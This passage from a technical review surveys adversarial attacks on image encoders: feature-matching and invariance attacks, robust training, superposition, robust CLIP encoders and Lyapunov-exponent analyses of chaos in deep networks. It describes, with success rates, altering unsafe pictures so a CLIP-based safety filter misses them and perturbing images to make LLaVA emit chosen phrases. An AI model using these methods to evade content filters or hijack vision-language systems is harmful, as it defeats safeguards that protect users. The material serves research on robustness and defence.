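Balasubramanian and colleagues explored how far a network's output can stay the same as the picture changes. Their method might start from a photograph of a goose and move towards one of a Scottish terrier. At each step it takes the direction to the terrier, Δ, and removes the part that would change the network's confidence in "goose":

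step = η · (Δ − (g·Δ / ‖g‖²) g)

Here g is the gradient of the loss for "goose" and η sets the step length. A small correction restores any lost confidence, and the walk stops if confidence falls too far.

The final picture looks like the terrier, but the network still classifies it as a goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated this for about 1,000 source photographs with five targets each. They also measured the network's confidence in the source's class along the straight line from each source to each final picture, and across the triangles formed by a source and two of its final pictures. The table gives averages for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer, with ordinary and robust training.

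| Network | Difference between final picture and target, in grey levels | Confidence at source | Confidence along lines | Confidence across triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, robust | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The region of high confidence around a photograph of a goose thus has long, straight arms that reach almost to photographs of other classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues call the region star-like and suggest that it may have as many arms as there are images in all other classes. Confidence drops quickly if the picture moves even slightly past the end of an arm.

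A terrier photograph that a model labels "goose" after a typical change of 2 levels is the result of an ordinary label attack. The new finding is that the model also labels as "goose" every image on a straight line from the altered terrier to a real goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues discuss targeted label attacks together with feature matching, but the label attacks did not produce such a line. Across 1,000 pairs, ResNet-50 was confident of the target's class at both the altered source and the target, but its median confidence fell almost to zero in between.

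All this concerns confidence in one class, which is a single number. Features are much harder to hold constant. In a network made of linear pieces, keeping one number fixed rules out one direction per piece, so a path through 147 pieces still leaves about 150,381 of the 150,528 directions free. Keeping 1,024 features fixed can rule out 1,024 directions per piece, so 147 pieces could rule out all of them. In practice, the pieces may rule out many of the same directions. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman and colleagues argue that sets of very different images with similar features are connected, and illustrate this with one path built by repeated matching.

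Robust training made ResNet-50 more invariant across the triangles, though the figures for DeiT-S show no such increase. Tramèr and colleagues found a clearer drawback on MNIST. They altered digits by up to 40% of the brightness range at each pixel, trying to change which digit people saw. One network was proven to keep its correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of that size. Its labels agreed with people's for only 63% of 100 digits altered by an algorithm and 12% of 50 altered by hand. The proof was correct, but the original label was no longer right for many of these digits. Tramèr and colleagues note that such excess invariance in a network's decisions implies nothing about its feature layers.

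### Blind spots in current encoders

Even without an attack, current encoders miss differences that people can see. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that people could see a contrast distortion from about level 5.8 on the scale used, but the encoder InternViT-6B registered little difference between levels 5 and 20. This may not be a fault, since an encoder should ignore some changes in contrast.

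Missing part of the image is harder to excuse. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) reports that vision-language models read some positions in a grid poorly, and that the main weak positions were the same across different sizes of Qwen3-VL. In the InternVL family, further training with a language model made the encoder's spatial information much easier to recover, but many of its blind spots remained. The improvement suggests that some information that seems lost is present in the features but hard to read.

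Different models also tend to respond weakly to blurring in the same images. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) ranks images by how strongly each model responds when part of the image is blurred, then compares the rankings across 15 pairs of models. The average rank correlation was 0.40, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.51 within model families and 0.37 between them. The paper suggests that the agreement comes from similar pretraining, since models from different families have little else in common. Some of it may come from the test images instead, because any competent model can ignore a blurred region that is irrelevant to the question.

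## The view that ordinary training is the cause

Steep directions and ignored detail help explain how one image can take on another's features, but not why a trained extractor has steep directions or ignores detail. The usual training objective may simply do nothing to prevent either. It depends only on the network's outputs for unaltered photographs, so the training loss stays the same even if slightly altering a photograph would change its features wildly. Researchers can test this idea by training the same kind of network differently and then repeating the search for a matched image.

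### Training on worst-case images

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss over labelled images (x, y). Robust training puts a second search inside the first:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + d, y) ]

The inner search looks for the change d, within the budget ε, that raises the current network's loss the most. The outer search then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that altered image. The two steps repeat with a new d each time, because a change that fooled the network before its weights were adjusted may not fool it afterward.

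In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 classifiers this way and compared them with ordinary ones. They limited the Euclidean length of each change to 3.0, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, and used seven gradient steps to search for it. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 pixel values, a change of that length shifts each one by about 2 grey levels out of 255.

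The loss in this procedure concerns only labels. It includes no target images or feature distances, so any effect on feature matching is a by-product.

### The same search on two networks

Engstrom and colleagues matched features at the last layer before the class scores. Most of their results come from Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the classes in ImageNet (the photograph collection used for ILSVRC) into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects. They repeated the matching on the full collection and got nearly identical results.

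The search first ran for 10,000 steps with practically no limit on how much it could change the image. In the ordinary network, the matched images often still looked like their sources. In the robust network, they came to look like their targets, showing recognisably the same things, though not as exact copies. This happened when the search started from different photographs or from random noise, and even when the target belonged to a class that the network had never seen.

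Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the image could move from the source and plotted how close its features could get to the target's. For each radius r, the curve shows

smallest ‖f(x + d) − f(t)‖ / ‖f(t)‖ that the search finds with ‖d‖ ≤ r

This differs from the distance ratio only in dividing by the length of the target's feature vector.

The ordinary network's curve falls close to zero while the image is still near the source. The robust network's curve gets close to zero only when the radius is much larger than the training budget of 3.0. For comparison, two photographs that differ by 80 grey levels in every pixel value are about 122 apart on this scale. Even at small radii, where the copy is poor, the altered image shows some recognisable parts of the target.

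The failure to find matches at small radii is better evidence than most failed searches, because the same kind of search did find matches in the robust network at larger radii. The search may still have missed good matches near the source.

The number of features can't explain the difference either, since both networks have 2,048. By the earlier estimate for a random linear map, that many features could be copied exactly with a typical change of about 9 levels, which would leave the source looking the same apart from some noise. In the robust network, the search could copy the features only by making the image look like the target. Presumably robust training had shifted the network's sensitivity to directions in which photographs visibly differ.

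This is the clearest evidence that chaos is not a general property of deep features. The two networks have the same layers and learned from the same photographs, so if depth and non-linearity were enough to make features chaotic, both should be equally easy to manipulate.

However, the robust network was less accurate on unaltered photographs. It classified 92.4% correctly on Restricted ImageNet, against 98.0% for the ordinary network, and 57.9% on the full ImageNet, against 76.1%. When the photographs were adversarially altered within the limit used in training, the robust network still classified 81.9% correctly on Restricted ImageNet but only 35.2% on the full ImageNet, which is harder. The ordinary network scored below 5% on both.

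### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

If a different objective makes features harder to copy, ordinary training must leave something in the network that robust training removes or keeps out. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that this something is real information about the label, in patterns too faint for people to notice.

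They use "feature" for any function g that turns an image into a single number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, such a pattern is useful if it goes with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

useful: average of y · g(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of [ minimum over allowed d of y · g(x + d) ] > 0

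A non-robust feature helps a model predict an image's label, but a small, deliberately chosen change to the image can make the feature unreliable. Ordinary training does not penalize a model for using such a feature, since it lowers the loss as well as any other pattern does.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea with feature matching. For each training photograph, they picked another at random, changed it until its features matched the first one's, and gave it the first one's label. When they matched features with an ordinary network, the changed images tended to look like the randomly chosen photographs, so most of the labels seemed wrong. A new network trained only on these images still did well on normal test photographs, but it had almost no robustness. When they used a robust network for the matching, a new network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images had both good accuracy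 and considerable robustness.

The matched images therefore contained something that helps classify real photographs. Networks with other structures also learned from them, so the images weren't just a way of passing on the first network's weights.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a new class, then relabelled it to match. When they chose the new classes at random, a network trained on the result scored 63.3% on normal CIFAR10 test images, where guessing would score 10%. They also tried a fixed rule that gave every image of one class the same wrong label. The visible content of the images then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, but the new network still scored 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the fixed rule.

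The fixed rule gives lower scores than random labels but better evidence, because under it the visible content can only hurt performance. With random labels, some of that content might match the new label by chance and help a little.

### Why useful patterns make features fragile

Ilyas and colleagues also work out a simple case exactly. Each image is a list of numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other. If the numbers vary independently, the best classifier gives the i-th number a weight of μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is its variance. A faint but very reliable number therefore gets an enormous weight. Robust training leaves μ unchanged but replaces each variance with

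σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ is smaller for larger budgets. The extra terms hardly matter for a number that already varies a lot, but they greatly reduce the weight of one that barely varies.

Take an image with two numbers. The first has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so it is easy to see but unreliable. The second has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0001, so it is faint but almost never wrong. With λ = 10, the formulas give:

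| | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the first number | 1 | 0.84 |
| Weight of the second number | 1,000 | 0.97 |
| Shortest change that flips the label of an average image | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | almost 100% | about 87% |

The ordinary classifier is right to rely on the second number, but the huge weight it gives that number makes it fragile. The same example shows why making a classifier robust can reduce its accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this loss isn't inevitable, because in some similar problems a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

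Hidden patterns explain only some of the images that fool networks. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran made images that fool a network without using such patterns, and that a new network trained on those images learned nothing useful.

It is also unclear how far the account applies to modern encoders, many of which learn without class labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features, which they call "paradigm-wise shortcuts", were of little use for other kinds of training, such as filling in masked parts of an image. They also found that encoders trained without labels on data containing only robust features were still largely non-robust, so removing the faint patterns from the data isn't always enough to make an encoder robust.

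### Many concepts in few directions

Two papers from 2025 look for the weakness in how a network stores what it has learned. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has features, so it assigns them directions that overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If concept i is present with strength aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, the features are h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and reading off concept j gives

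vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over the other concepts i

Interference is the sum of small contributions. It is usually small because a photograph contains only a few concepts at once, but someone who can choose the input can make many of these contributions add up.

This suggests how one image could copy another's features. Suppose two features encode three concepts: sand along (1, 0), brickwork along (0, 1) and zebras along (0.71, 0.71). A picture of a zebra then has the features (0.71, 0.71), and so does a picture with no zebra but with sand and brickwork at a strength of 0.71 each. With thousands of concepts to combine, each one could be much fainter.

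Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks whose true labels they could calculate after any change. If a matrix W compresses the input and class c has the direction w_c, the most effective small change for turning class j into class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

This change also alters inputs unrelated to either class, wherever their directions overlap with the difference. A gradient search found almost the same attacks, with a cosine similarity to the formula of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class its own direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

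Image classifiers fit the theory less well. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the class scores of vision transformers and measured how well the overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. On CIFAR10, which has 10 classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions but 0.16 when it had 10. Attacks still succeeded with 10 dimensions, so overlap between class directions can't be the only weakness. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

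In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied small networks given 100 concepts to represent in 20 dimensions. Robust training reduced the number of concepts the networks represented. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the ordinarily trained one had about twice as much interference between concepts, on average, as the robustly trained one.

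Sparse autoencoders gave an indirect measure of how much concepts overlap in a real classifier, ResNet-18. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a network's features from a few active concepts in a large dictionary. The reconstructions were more accurate for robust networks than for ordinary ones, as one would expect if robust networks' concepts overlap less. In the ordinary network, a multi-step attack raised the number of active concepts at the last stage from 126 to 351.

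Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they could not show that it caused the fragility there. The two accounts are also hard to separate, because if robust training makes a network drop faint patterns, the network has fewer concepts to store and less need for overlap. Neither paper on superposition tried to copy one image's features into another, so the link between superposition and feature matching remains an inference.

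### The objection from untrained networks

The random-weight test seems to count against all of this, since Sabour and colleagues could copy features in untrained networks. Neither faint predictive patterns nor crowded concepts can explain that result.

Robust training can remove a weakness that ordinary training did not create. The network's starting weights already have this weakness, and ordinary training puts no pressure on the network to correct it, whereas robust training does so at every step. In CaffeNet, ordinary training also made it easier to copy another image's features under a tight cap on changes to the image.

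The evidence supports the claim that ordinary training leaves the weakness in place and can make it worse, although the same structure with other weights is much harder to exploit. Calling ordinary training the "cause" is too strong if that means features would be safe without it.

### Robust encoders in 2025 and 2026

Training a modern image encoder from scratch is expensive, so most attempts to make one robust start from an existing encoder. FARE, a method that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes CLIP with an objective that concerns the features themselves:

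minimise over θ: average over x of [ maximum over |dᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖f(x + d) − f₀(x)‖² ]

Here f₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and f is the new one with weights θ. The new encoder should give the altered photograph the same features that f₀ gives the unaltered one. This directly discourages copying, needs no labels, and keeps the features similar enough for f to replace f₀ in an existing system.

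Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested such an encoder with an attack close to feature matching. They built a filter that gives a picture the label of whichever of 1,500 labelled pictures has the most similar features. They then altered unsafe pictures to move their features towards those of 16 safe ones, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels, twice the limit used in the fine-tuning. The share of unsafe pictures that the filter recognised fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP, and from 92.2% to 75.0% with the robust version.

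The attack was more successful in the other direction. When Croce and colleagues altered safe pictures to resemble unsafe ones, the robust encoder's score fell from 88.6% to 50.6%. These scores are based on which labelled picture was nearest and don't measure how close the features came.

They also started from a plain grey image and searched for one whose features matched a photograph's. The search produced what looked like noise with ordinary CLIP and a recognisable version of the photograph with the robust encoder, much as in the ResNet-50 experiments. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with text in *Robustness in Both Domains*. When they made CLIP's text encoder robust, they could reconstruct a text from its features more accurately.

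Robustness does not always reduce accuracy. When Croce and colleagues used the features to predict which of two images people would find more similar to a third, one robust CLIP encoder was right 90.6% of the time and its ordinary counterpart 87.2%.

Fine-tuning for robustness usually makes a model much less accurate at naming objects in unaltered images. In *LORE*, Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025) measured average accuracy on 13 image collections not used in the fine-tuning. Ordinary CLIP scored 64.0% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack at a cap of 4 levels. FARE scored 44.7% and 18.2%. Their own method, LORE, which also limits how far the features of unaltered images may drift from the original ones, scored 50.2% and 22.5%. With caps of 8 or 10 levels, fine-tuning with the plain FARE objective became unstable, and accuracy on unaltered images dropped sharply.

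Part of the loss may come from a general drop in sensitivity. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that fine-tuned encoders respond much less even to random noise, so they may also miss fine detail that matters.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used robust training from the start, on billions of captioned images, instead of fine-tuning on a small collection. The table compares their encoder, ΔCLIP, with the original CLIP and two fine-tuned versions, FARE and TeCoA (which uses class labels). Each pair of figures gives accuracy on unaltered images and under attack at a cap of 4 levels. ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers find difficult, and EuroSAT contains satellite images.

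| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% / 0% | 77.5% / 0% | 61.4% / 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% / 42.5% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 22.5% / 6.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% / 35.4% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 18.2% / 11.1% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% / 60.0% | 46.1% / 21.6% | 37.8% / 5.0% |

ΔCLIP loses little accuracy on ImageNet and keeps most of it under attack. Its lower score on ImageNet-A may reflect its training data, because an ordinary CLIP model trained on public data scores only 46.5% there. But the same ordinary model scores 62.3% on the satellite images in EuroSAT, so these remain a real weakness for ΔCLIP. ΔCLIP is also larger than the other models and learned from different data, so robust training may not explain all of its results. Wang and colleagues estimate that robust training often takes 5 to 10 times as much additional computing as ordinary training.

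The gains carry over only partly to chatbots that use these encoders. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports caption scores for LLaVA, an open vision-language model. With a robustly fine-tuned encoder, LLaVA scored 106.8 on unaltered photographs, 60.7 at a cap of 4 levels and 38.1 at a cap of 8. With ordinary CLIP, the scores were 121.3, 12.9 and 6.3. Newer fine-tuning methods have made modest progress at the larger cap. The method in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) improves on FARE by 1.8 points in captioning and 1.4 percentage points in answering questions.

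Many existing systems have no robust encoder to switch to. *Dithering Defense* (2026) cites PaliGemma, whose language model works with a frozen SigLIP encoder, and concludes that robust training would mean retraining the whole system. FARE is meant to avoid this by keeping its features close to the original encoder's, but the lower caption scores on unaltered photographs suggest it is an imperfect replacement.

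Even the strongest encoders fail when the cap is large enough. Wang and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six exact phrases, using ten photographs for each. With ΔCLIP as the encoder, none of the attacks worked at a cap of 4 levels, but at 16 levels one phrase appeared in 90% of attempts. Robust training of the whole system, including the language model, reduced the average success rate at 16 levels to 3.3%. The photographs altered to attack these more robust systems often seemed to show parts of the wanted phrase as writing.

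## Whether trained networks are chaotic in the mathematical sense

Robust training shows that deep features are not always chaotic, but the ordinarily trained networks in the copying experiments could still be. Mathematicians define chaos in several ways, and trained networks meet some of these definitions much better than others.

### Sensitivity and mixing

Chaos theory studies systems that apply a rule to their own state over and over. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) gives a simple example. The state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so 0.6 becomes 0.2. Starting from 0.37, the system goes through 0.74, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84. Starting from 0.38, it goes through 0.76, 0.52, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. If we join the ends of the line from 0 to 1 to make a circle, so that 0.99 and 0.01 are 0.02 apart,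 the gap between the two paths doubles at every step and grows from 0.01 to 0.32 in five steps.

This is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, meaning that the paths of two states soon separate however close together they start. But a rule that doubles any number on an endless line also separates neighbours at this rate, and it is not considered chaotic. Textbook definitions therefore add another condition, often mixing, which means that any small region of starting points eventually spreads over the whole space. In Kent's example, a stretch of length 0.01 would be 1.28 long after seven doublings, which is longer than the circle, so it covers the whole circle. For any target number, some starting point in the original stretch therefore lands on it.

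The claim about the food photograph resembles mixing more than sensitivity. Sensitivity requires only that some slightly altered copies have features far from the original's. The captions Chaturvedi and Garain obtained from such copies suggest a stronger property, in which the small region around one photograph spreads over much of feature space.

Mixing has a weak version, called topological mixing, and a strong version, called statistical mixing. Topological mixing requires only that, from some step onwards, at least one point from the small region lies in any target region we choose. Statistical mixing requires the right proportion of points to lie there, so a target region filling 5% of the space eventually holds 5% of the points that started close together. Kent's example has both properties. Feature matching looks for a single image that matches the target features, so its success can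 only be evidence for something like topological mixing.

No extractor can be fully mixing. Mixing applies to regions of any size, given enough steps, but an extractor has a fixed number of layers and its features change continuously. If the limit on changes to the image is small enough, every altered image must keep nearly the same features as the source. The success rates that Zhang and colleagues measured already fall steeply as this limit tightens. At most, one can ask whether the region around a photograph keeps spreading as the network gets deeper, as it would in a chaotic system.

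### Exponents for a finite number of layers

The usual measure of sensitivity is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny difference δ grows per step:

λ = limit of (1/L) · ln(‖δ after L steps‖ / ‖δ at the start‖) as L grows without end

In Kent's example the exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69. Small differences grow exponentially when the exponent is positive and die out when it is negative. In a system with many dimensions, the rate depends on the direction of the difference, so there is a spectrum of exponents. As Clark (2026) explains in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, a difference in an arbitrary direction nearly always has some component along the fastest-growing direction. That component eventually dominates, and the difference grows at the highest rate. Given enough time, an attacker therefore doesn't need to choose the direction carefully in a chaotic system.

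Clark's network is a good example of a chaotic neural network. It is recurrent, so it feeds its output back in as input, and it can do this indefinitely, applying the same random weights at every step. Under these conditions, a theorem by Oseledets guarantees that the limit exists and is the same for all typical starting states. Clark derived the whole spectrum for very large networks, a problem that had been open for nearly four decades, and showed that the number of growing directions rises in proportion to the number of neurons. Even this network does not spread small regions over every possible state. In earlier simulations that Clark cites, the set of states it settled into had fewer than about a tenth as many dimensions as the network had neurons.

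An image extractor does not meet the theorem's conditions. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, point out that its weights change from layer to layer and that the number of neurons may change too. It also stops early. Language models have between 6 and about 100 layers, which Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, considers too few for a limit to mean anything, and CaffeNet has only seven up to FC7. Researchers therefore use the finite-time Lyapunov exponent:

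λ(x) = (1/L) · ln s₁(x)

Here s₁(x) is the largest singular value of the Jacobian for image x after L layers. The result varies from image to image and describes the most sensitive direction, not a typical one.

The exponent also depends on the units. If we express CaffeNet's pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, every slope becomes 255 times as large, which adds ln(255)/7, or 0.79, to the exponent at FC7. That can turn a negative exponent into a positive one without any change in the network. Over 1,000 layers the same switch would add less than 0.006, and as the number of layers goes to infinity it would add nothing. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (Kuehn and Wöhrer, 2026) similarly warns that choices that hardly matter over an infinite time can matter a great deal over a short one. A positive exponent in a seven-layer network is therefore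 weak evidence of chaos by itself. The way sensitivity changes with depth is more informative.

### Order and chaos in random networks

For networks with random weights, theory answers this question well. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied very wide networks in which each weight is drawn at random with variance σ²/N, where N is the number of neurons in the previous layer. They calculated the factor by which a layer typically multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical inputs:

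χ = σ² · average of φ′(√q · z)²

Here φ′ is the slope of the layer's non-linear rule, q is the average squared input to a neuron, and z is a random number from the standard bell curve. Nearby inputs move together when χ is below 1, which is the network's ordered phase, and move apart when χ is above 1, which is its chaotic phase. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) notes that the corresponding exponent is half the logarithm of χ. In the networks studied there, the exponent is negative when the non-linear rule tanh dominates and positive when another rule, Swish, does.

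A value of χ only slightly above 1 has a large effect in a deep network. If the squared distance grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer, the distance itself grows by √1.2, and over 50 layers by

1.2^(50/2) = 1.2²⁵ ≈ 95

A factor of 0.8 would instead shrink the distance to about 1/265 of its original size. Over CaffeNet's seven layers, a factor of 1.2 multiplies the distance by only about 1.9 (1.2^3.5). Poole and colleagues call the effect "transient chaos" because the growth stops at the last layer.

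The growth also has a limit, which matters more for copying than the rate. In the chaotic phase, the correlation between the features of any two inputs approaches the same value, which is below 1 and depends only on the network's settings. So two nearly identical photographs end up with features as different as those of two unrelated photographs. In the examples that Poole and colleagues computed with tanh, this took about 20 layers.

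A deep network in this state would be useless as a feature extractor, because the features of two similar dogs would be no closer than those of a dog and a teapot. Feature matching would also work poorly. Almost any small change to the source image would move its features far from where they started but leave them just as far from the target's, and the search would lack the reliable gradient it follows in trained extractors.

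Order, on the other hand, can make copying easier, because it crowds the features of all images together. Copying is easier at CaffeNet's late layers, and the cause could be this crowding or the smaller number of features there. The trend therefore does not by itself show that a small region spreads out with depth.

For networks that replace negatives with zero, even a positive exponent may be little evidence of chaos. The slope φ′ is 1 for half of the inputs and 0 for the other half, so χ is σ²/2. The common choice of σ² = 2 gives χ = 1, the border between order and chaos. Larger weights raise χ above 1, but if the network has no biases (constants added at each layer), they stretch all feature lists by the same factor. The distance ratio stays the same, and unrelated images still move closer together in direction. *Analysis on the Nonlinear Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Li, 2018) notes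 that even a linear system looks complex by the standard measures if its state can grow without limit, so for such networks it studies the angles of the features and ignores their lengths.

Whether a network starts in the ordered or the chaotic phase also affects whether it can learn. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated how many layers it takes for information about the similarity of two inputs to be lost. In the ordered phase this depth scale is −1/ln χ, which is 4.5 layers for χ = 0.8 and about 100 for χ = 0.99, and it becomes infinite at the border between the phases. They trained fully connected networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR10, and training worked only when the network was not much deeper than its depth scale. Far inside the ordered phase, gradients vanish as they pass back through the layers, and far inside the chaotic phase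 they explode. Very deep networks of this kind must therefore start close to the border, though training could still move them away from it.

### The argument that depth brings chaos

Li thinks that practical networks are chaotic and need to be, because two nearly identical inputs may belong to different classes, and the network must pull them far enough apart for its last layer to separate them. He proves that a tanh network can have an arbitrarily large exponent, given suitable weights and a suitable input. Real weights may not be like this, so he also computes exponents for random weights. These are more often positive when the layers are wider. Since practical networks are usually wide, he concludes that chaos exists in them.

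The proof shows that chaos is possible, and the simulations show that it is common before training, but neither includes a trained network. A network needs to separate close pairs of images only near the border between two classes, whereas chaos would have to be present around typical images.

*Is deeper better?* (Mori and Ueda, 2020) comes closer to testing whether trained networks are chaotic. Mori and Ueda trained networks on lists of random numbers with two kinds of label. "Local" labels depended on only two or three of the numbers, so changing one number could change the label, while "global" labels depended on all of them. Networks with seven hidden layers learned local labels better than networks with one, but the shallow networks did better with global labels. Mori and Ueda suggest that chaotic growth of small differences helps deep networks pick out the few numbers that matter. They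 also trained both kinds of network on labels chosen at random, which did not depend on any particular numbers. Changing a single number still altered the deep network's answers more easily than the shallow network's.

This is good evidence that depth can make a trained network more sensitive. It does not show exponential growth, because the stability experiment compared only two depths and recorded only whether the label changed.

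### What training does to the exponents

Storm and colleagues measured exponents in trained networks directly. Their simplest task was to tell whether a point in a plane lies inside or outside a circle, with 40,000 points for training and testing. They used tanh networks of several widths and depths, and every network got at least 98% of the answers right. In narrow, deep networks, the exponents were large in a thin ridge along the circle and much lower elsewhere.

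Storm and colleagues also followed the exponents during training in a network with eight hidden layers of 50 neurons. Training shifted the exponents until they centred around zero, whether the network started in the ordered phase, in the chaotic phase or on the border between the two. The researchers explain that the network needs positive exponents at the boundary between classes but can have negative ones elsewhere.

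On the ridge, the total stretch (s₁, not its rate per layer) levelled off as the network got deeper, whereas in a chaotic system it would keep growing. It levelled off because the task requires about the same total stretch at any depth. If the closest points on opposite sides of the circle are 0.01 apart and their outputs must differ by about 1, the network has to stretch that gap by a factor of about 100, however many layers it has. The exponent is then 0.58 with 8 layers and only 0.07 with 64.

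Storm and colleagues found a similar pattern on MNIST's handwritten digits, using a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons that classified 98.88% of the images correctly. In a two-dimensional map of the images, each digit formed a cluster. Exponents were very small or negative at the centres of the clusters and larger around their edges, and images with larger exponents were more often misclassified. They also gradually changed a 9 into an image that the network classified as a 4. The exponent started low, rose near the border between the two classes and fell again on the other side. The network was most sensitive in a narrow zone near the border, which is hard to reconcile with chaos everywhere.

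These networks have only 20 neurons in a hidden layer, compared with 4,096 in FC7, and the ridges faded as the networks got wider. In very wide networks, the largest singular value was nearly the same for every input. According to Kuehn and Wöhrer's summary of the work, the exponents in these wide networks were positive everywhere. The calm clusters may therefore not exist in full-sized image extractors.

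There is also a theoretical reason for caution about the ridges. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, prove that they depend on where in the network one measures and on how one trains it. Their simplest case has two classes, each a round cloud of points with a bell-shaped distribution. The best possible classifier gives a point at distance r from the border the probability

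p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αr))

where α is larger for classes that are easier to separate. The slope of p is αp(1 − p). With α = 4, the slope is 1 at the border but only about 0.07 at a distance of 1. The class score αr, which the network computes just before this last step, has a slope of 4 everywhere. The whole ridge comes from turning a score into a probability.

This holds for the usual cross-entropy loss. If the network instead learns to output +1 and −1 with a squared-error loss, as in Storm and colleagues' circle task, the scores themselves are steepest at the border. Panahi and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, sensitivity can be at a local minimum on a border. They also prove that a ridge appears in the hidden features only under further conditions. A map of exponents at the output therefore gives little information about the features that a copying attack targets.

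### Sensitivity and depth in larger networks

Kent measured how sensitivity depends on depth in full-sized classifiers. His susceptibility ratio compares the change in the class scores with the change in the image:

ψ = |h(x + d) − h(x)| / |d|

Here h gives the class scores, and d is a change found with five gradient steps that aim to move those scores as far as possible. The bars stand for the typical change per number, which makes lists of different lengths easier to compare. He averaged the ratio over photographs of food and over changes of different sizes.

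The ratio was 781 for ResNet-18, a classifier with 18 layers, and 847 for ResNet-152, which has 152. If sensitivity grew exponentially with depth, the exponent calculated from ResNet-18 would be ln(781)/18, or 0.37 per layer, and ResNet-152 would have a ratio of about 10²⁴. Its ratio was actually only 8% higher than ResNet-18's, although it has more than eight times as many layers.

The result could be due to the shortcuts in ResNets, which carry information past some layers, so Kent also built plain convolutional networks of different depths. The table shows those with 32 channels (sets of features) per layer. The last column gives the trained networks' sensitivity per layer, as an exponent would.

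| Layers | Untrained, on random noise | Trained, on photographs | ln ψ per layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 579 | 3.18 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1,470 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2,144 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 2,361 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 109.3 | 3,163 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 96.0 | 2,046 | 0.12 |

Between 4 and 32 layers, the untrained networks' sensitivity grew more than a hundredfold, roughly as chaos theory would predict, and then levelled off. The trained networks were far more sensitive at every depth, but going from 4 layers to 64 multiplied their sensitivity by only 1.4. Their rate per layer keeps falling with depth because a nearly constant total is spread over more layers, much as in Storm and colleagues' circle task.

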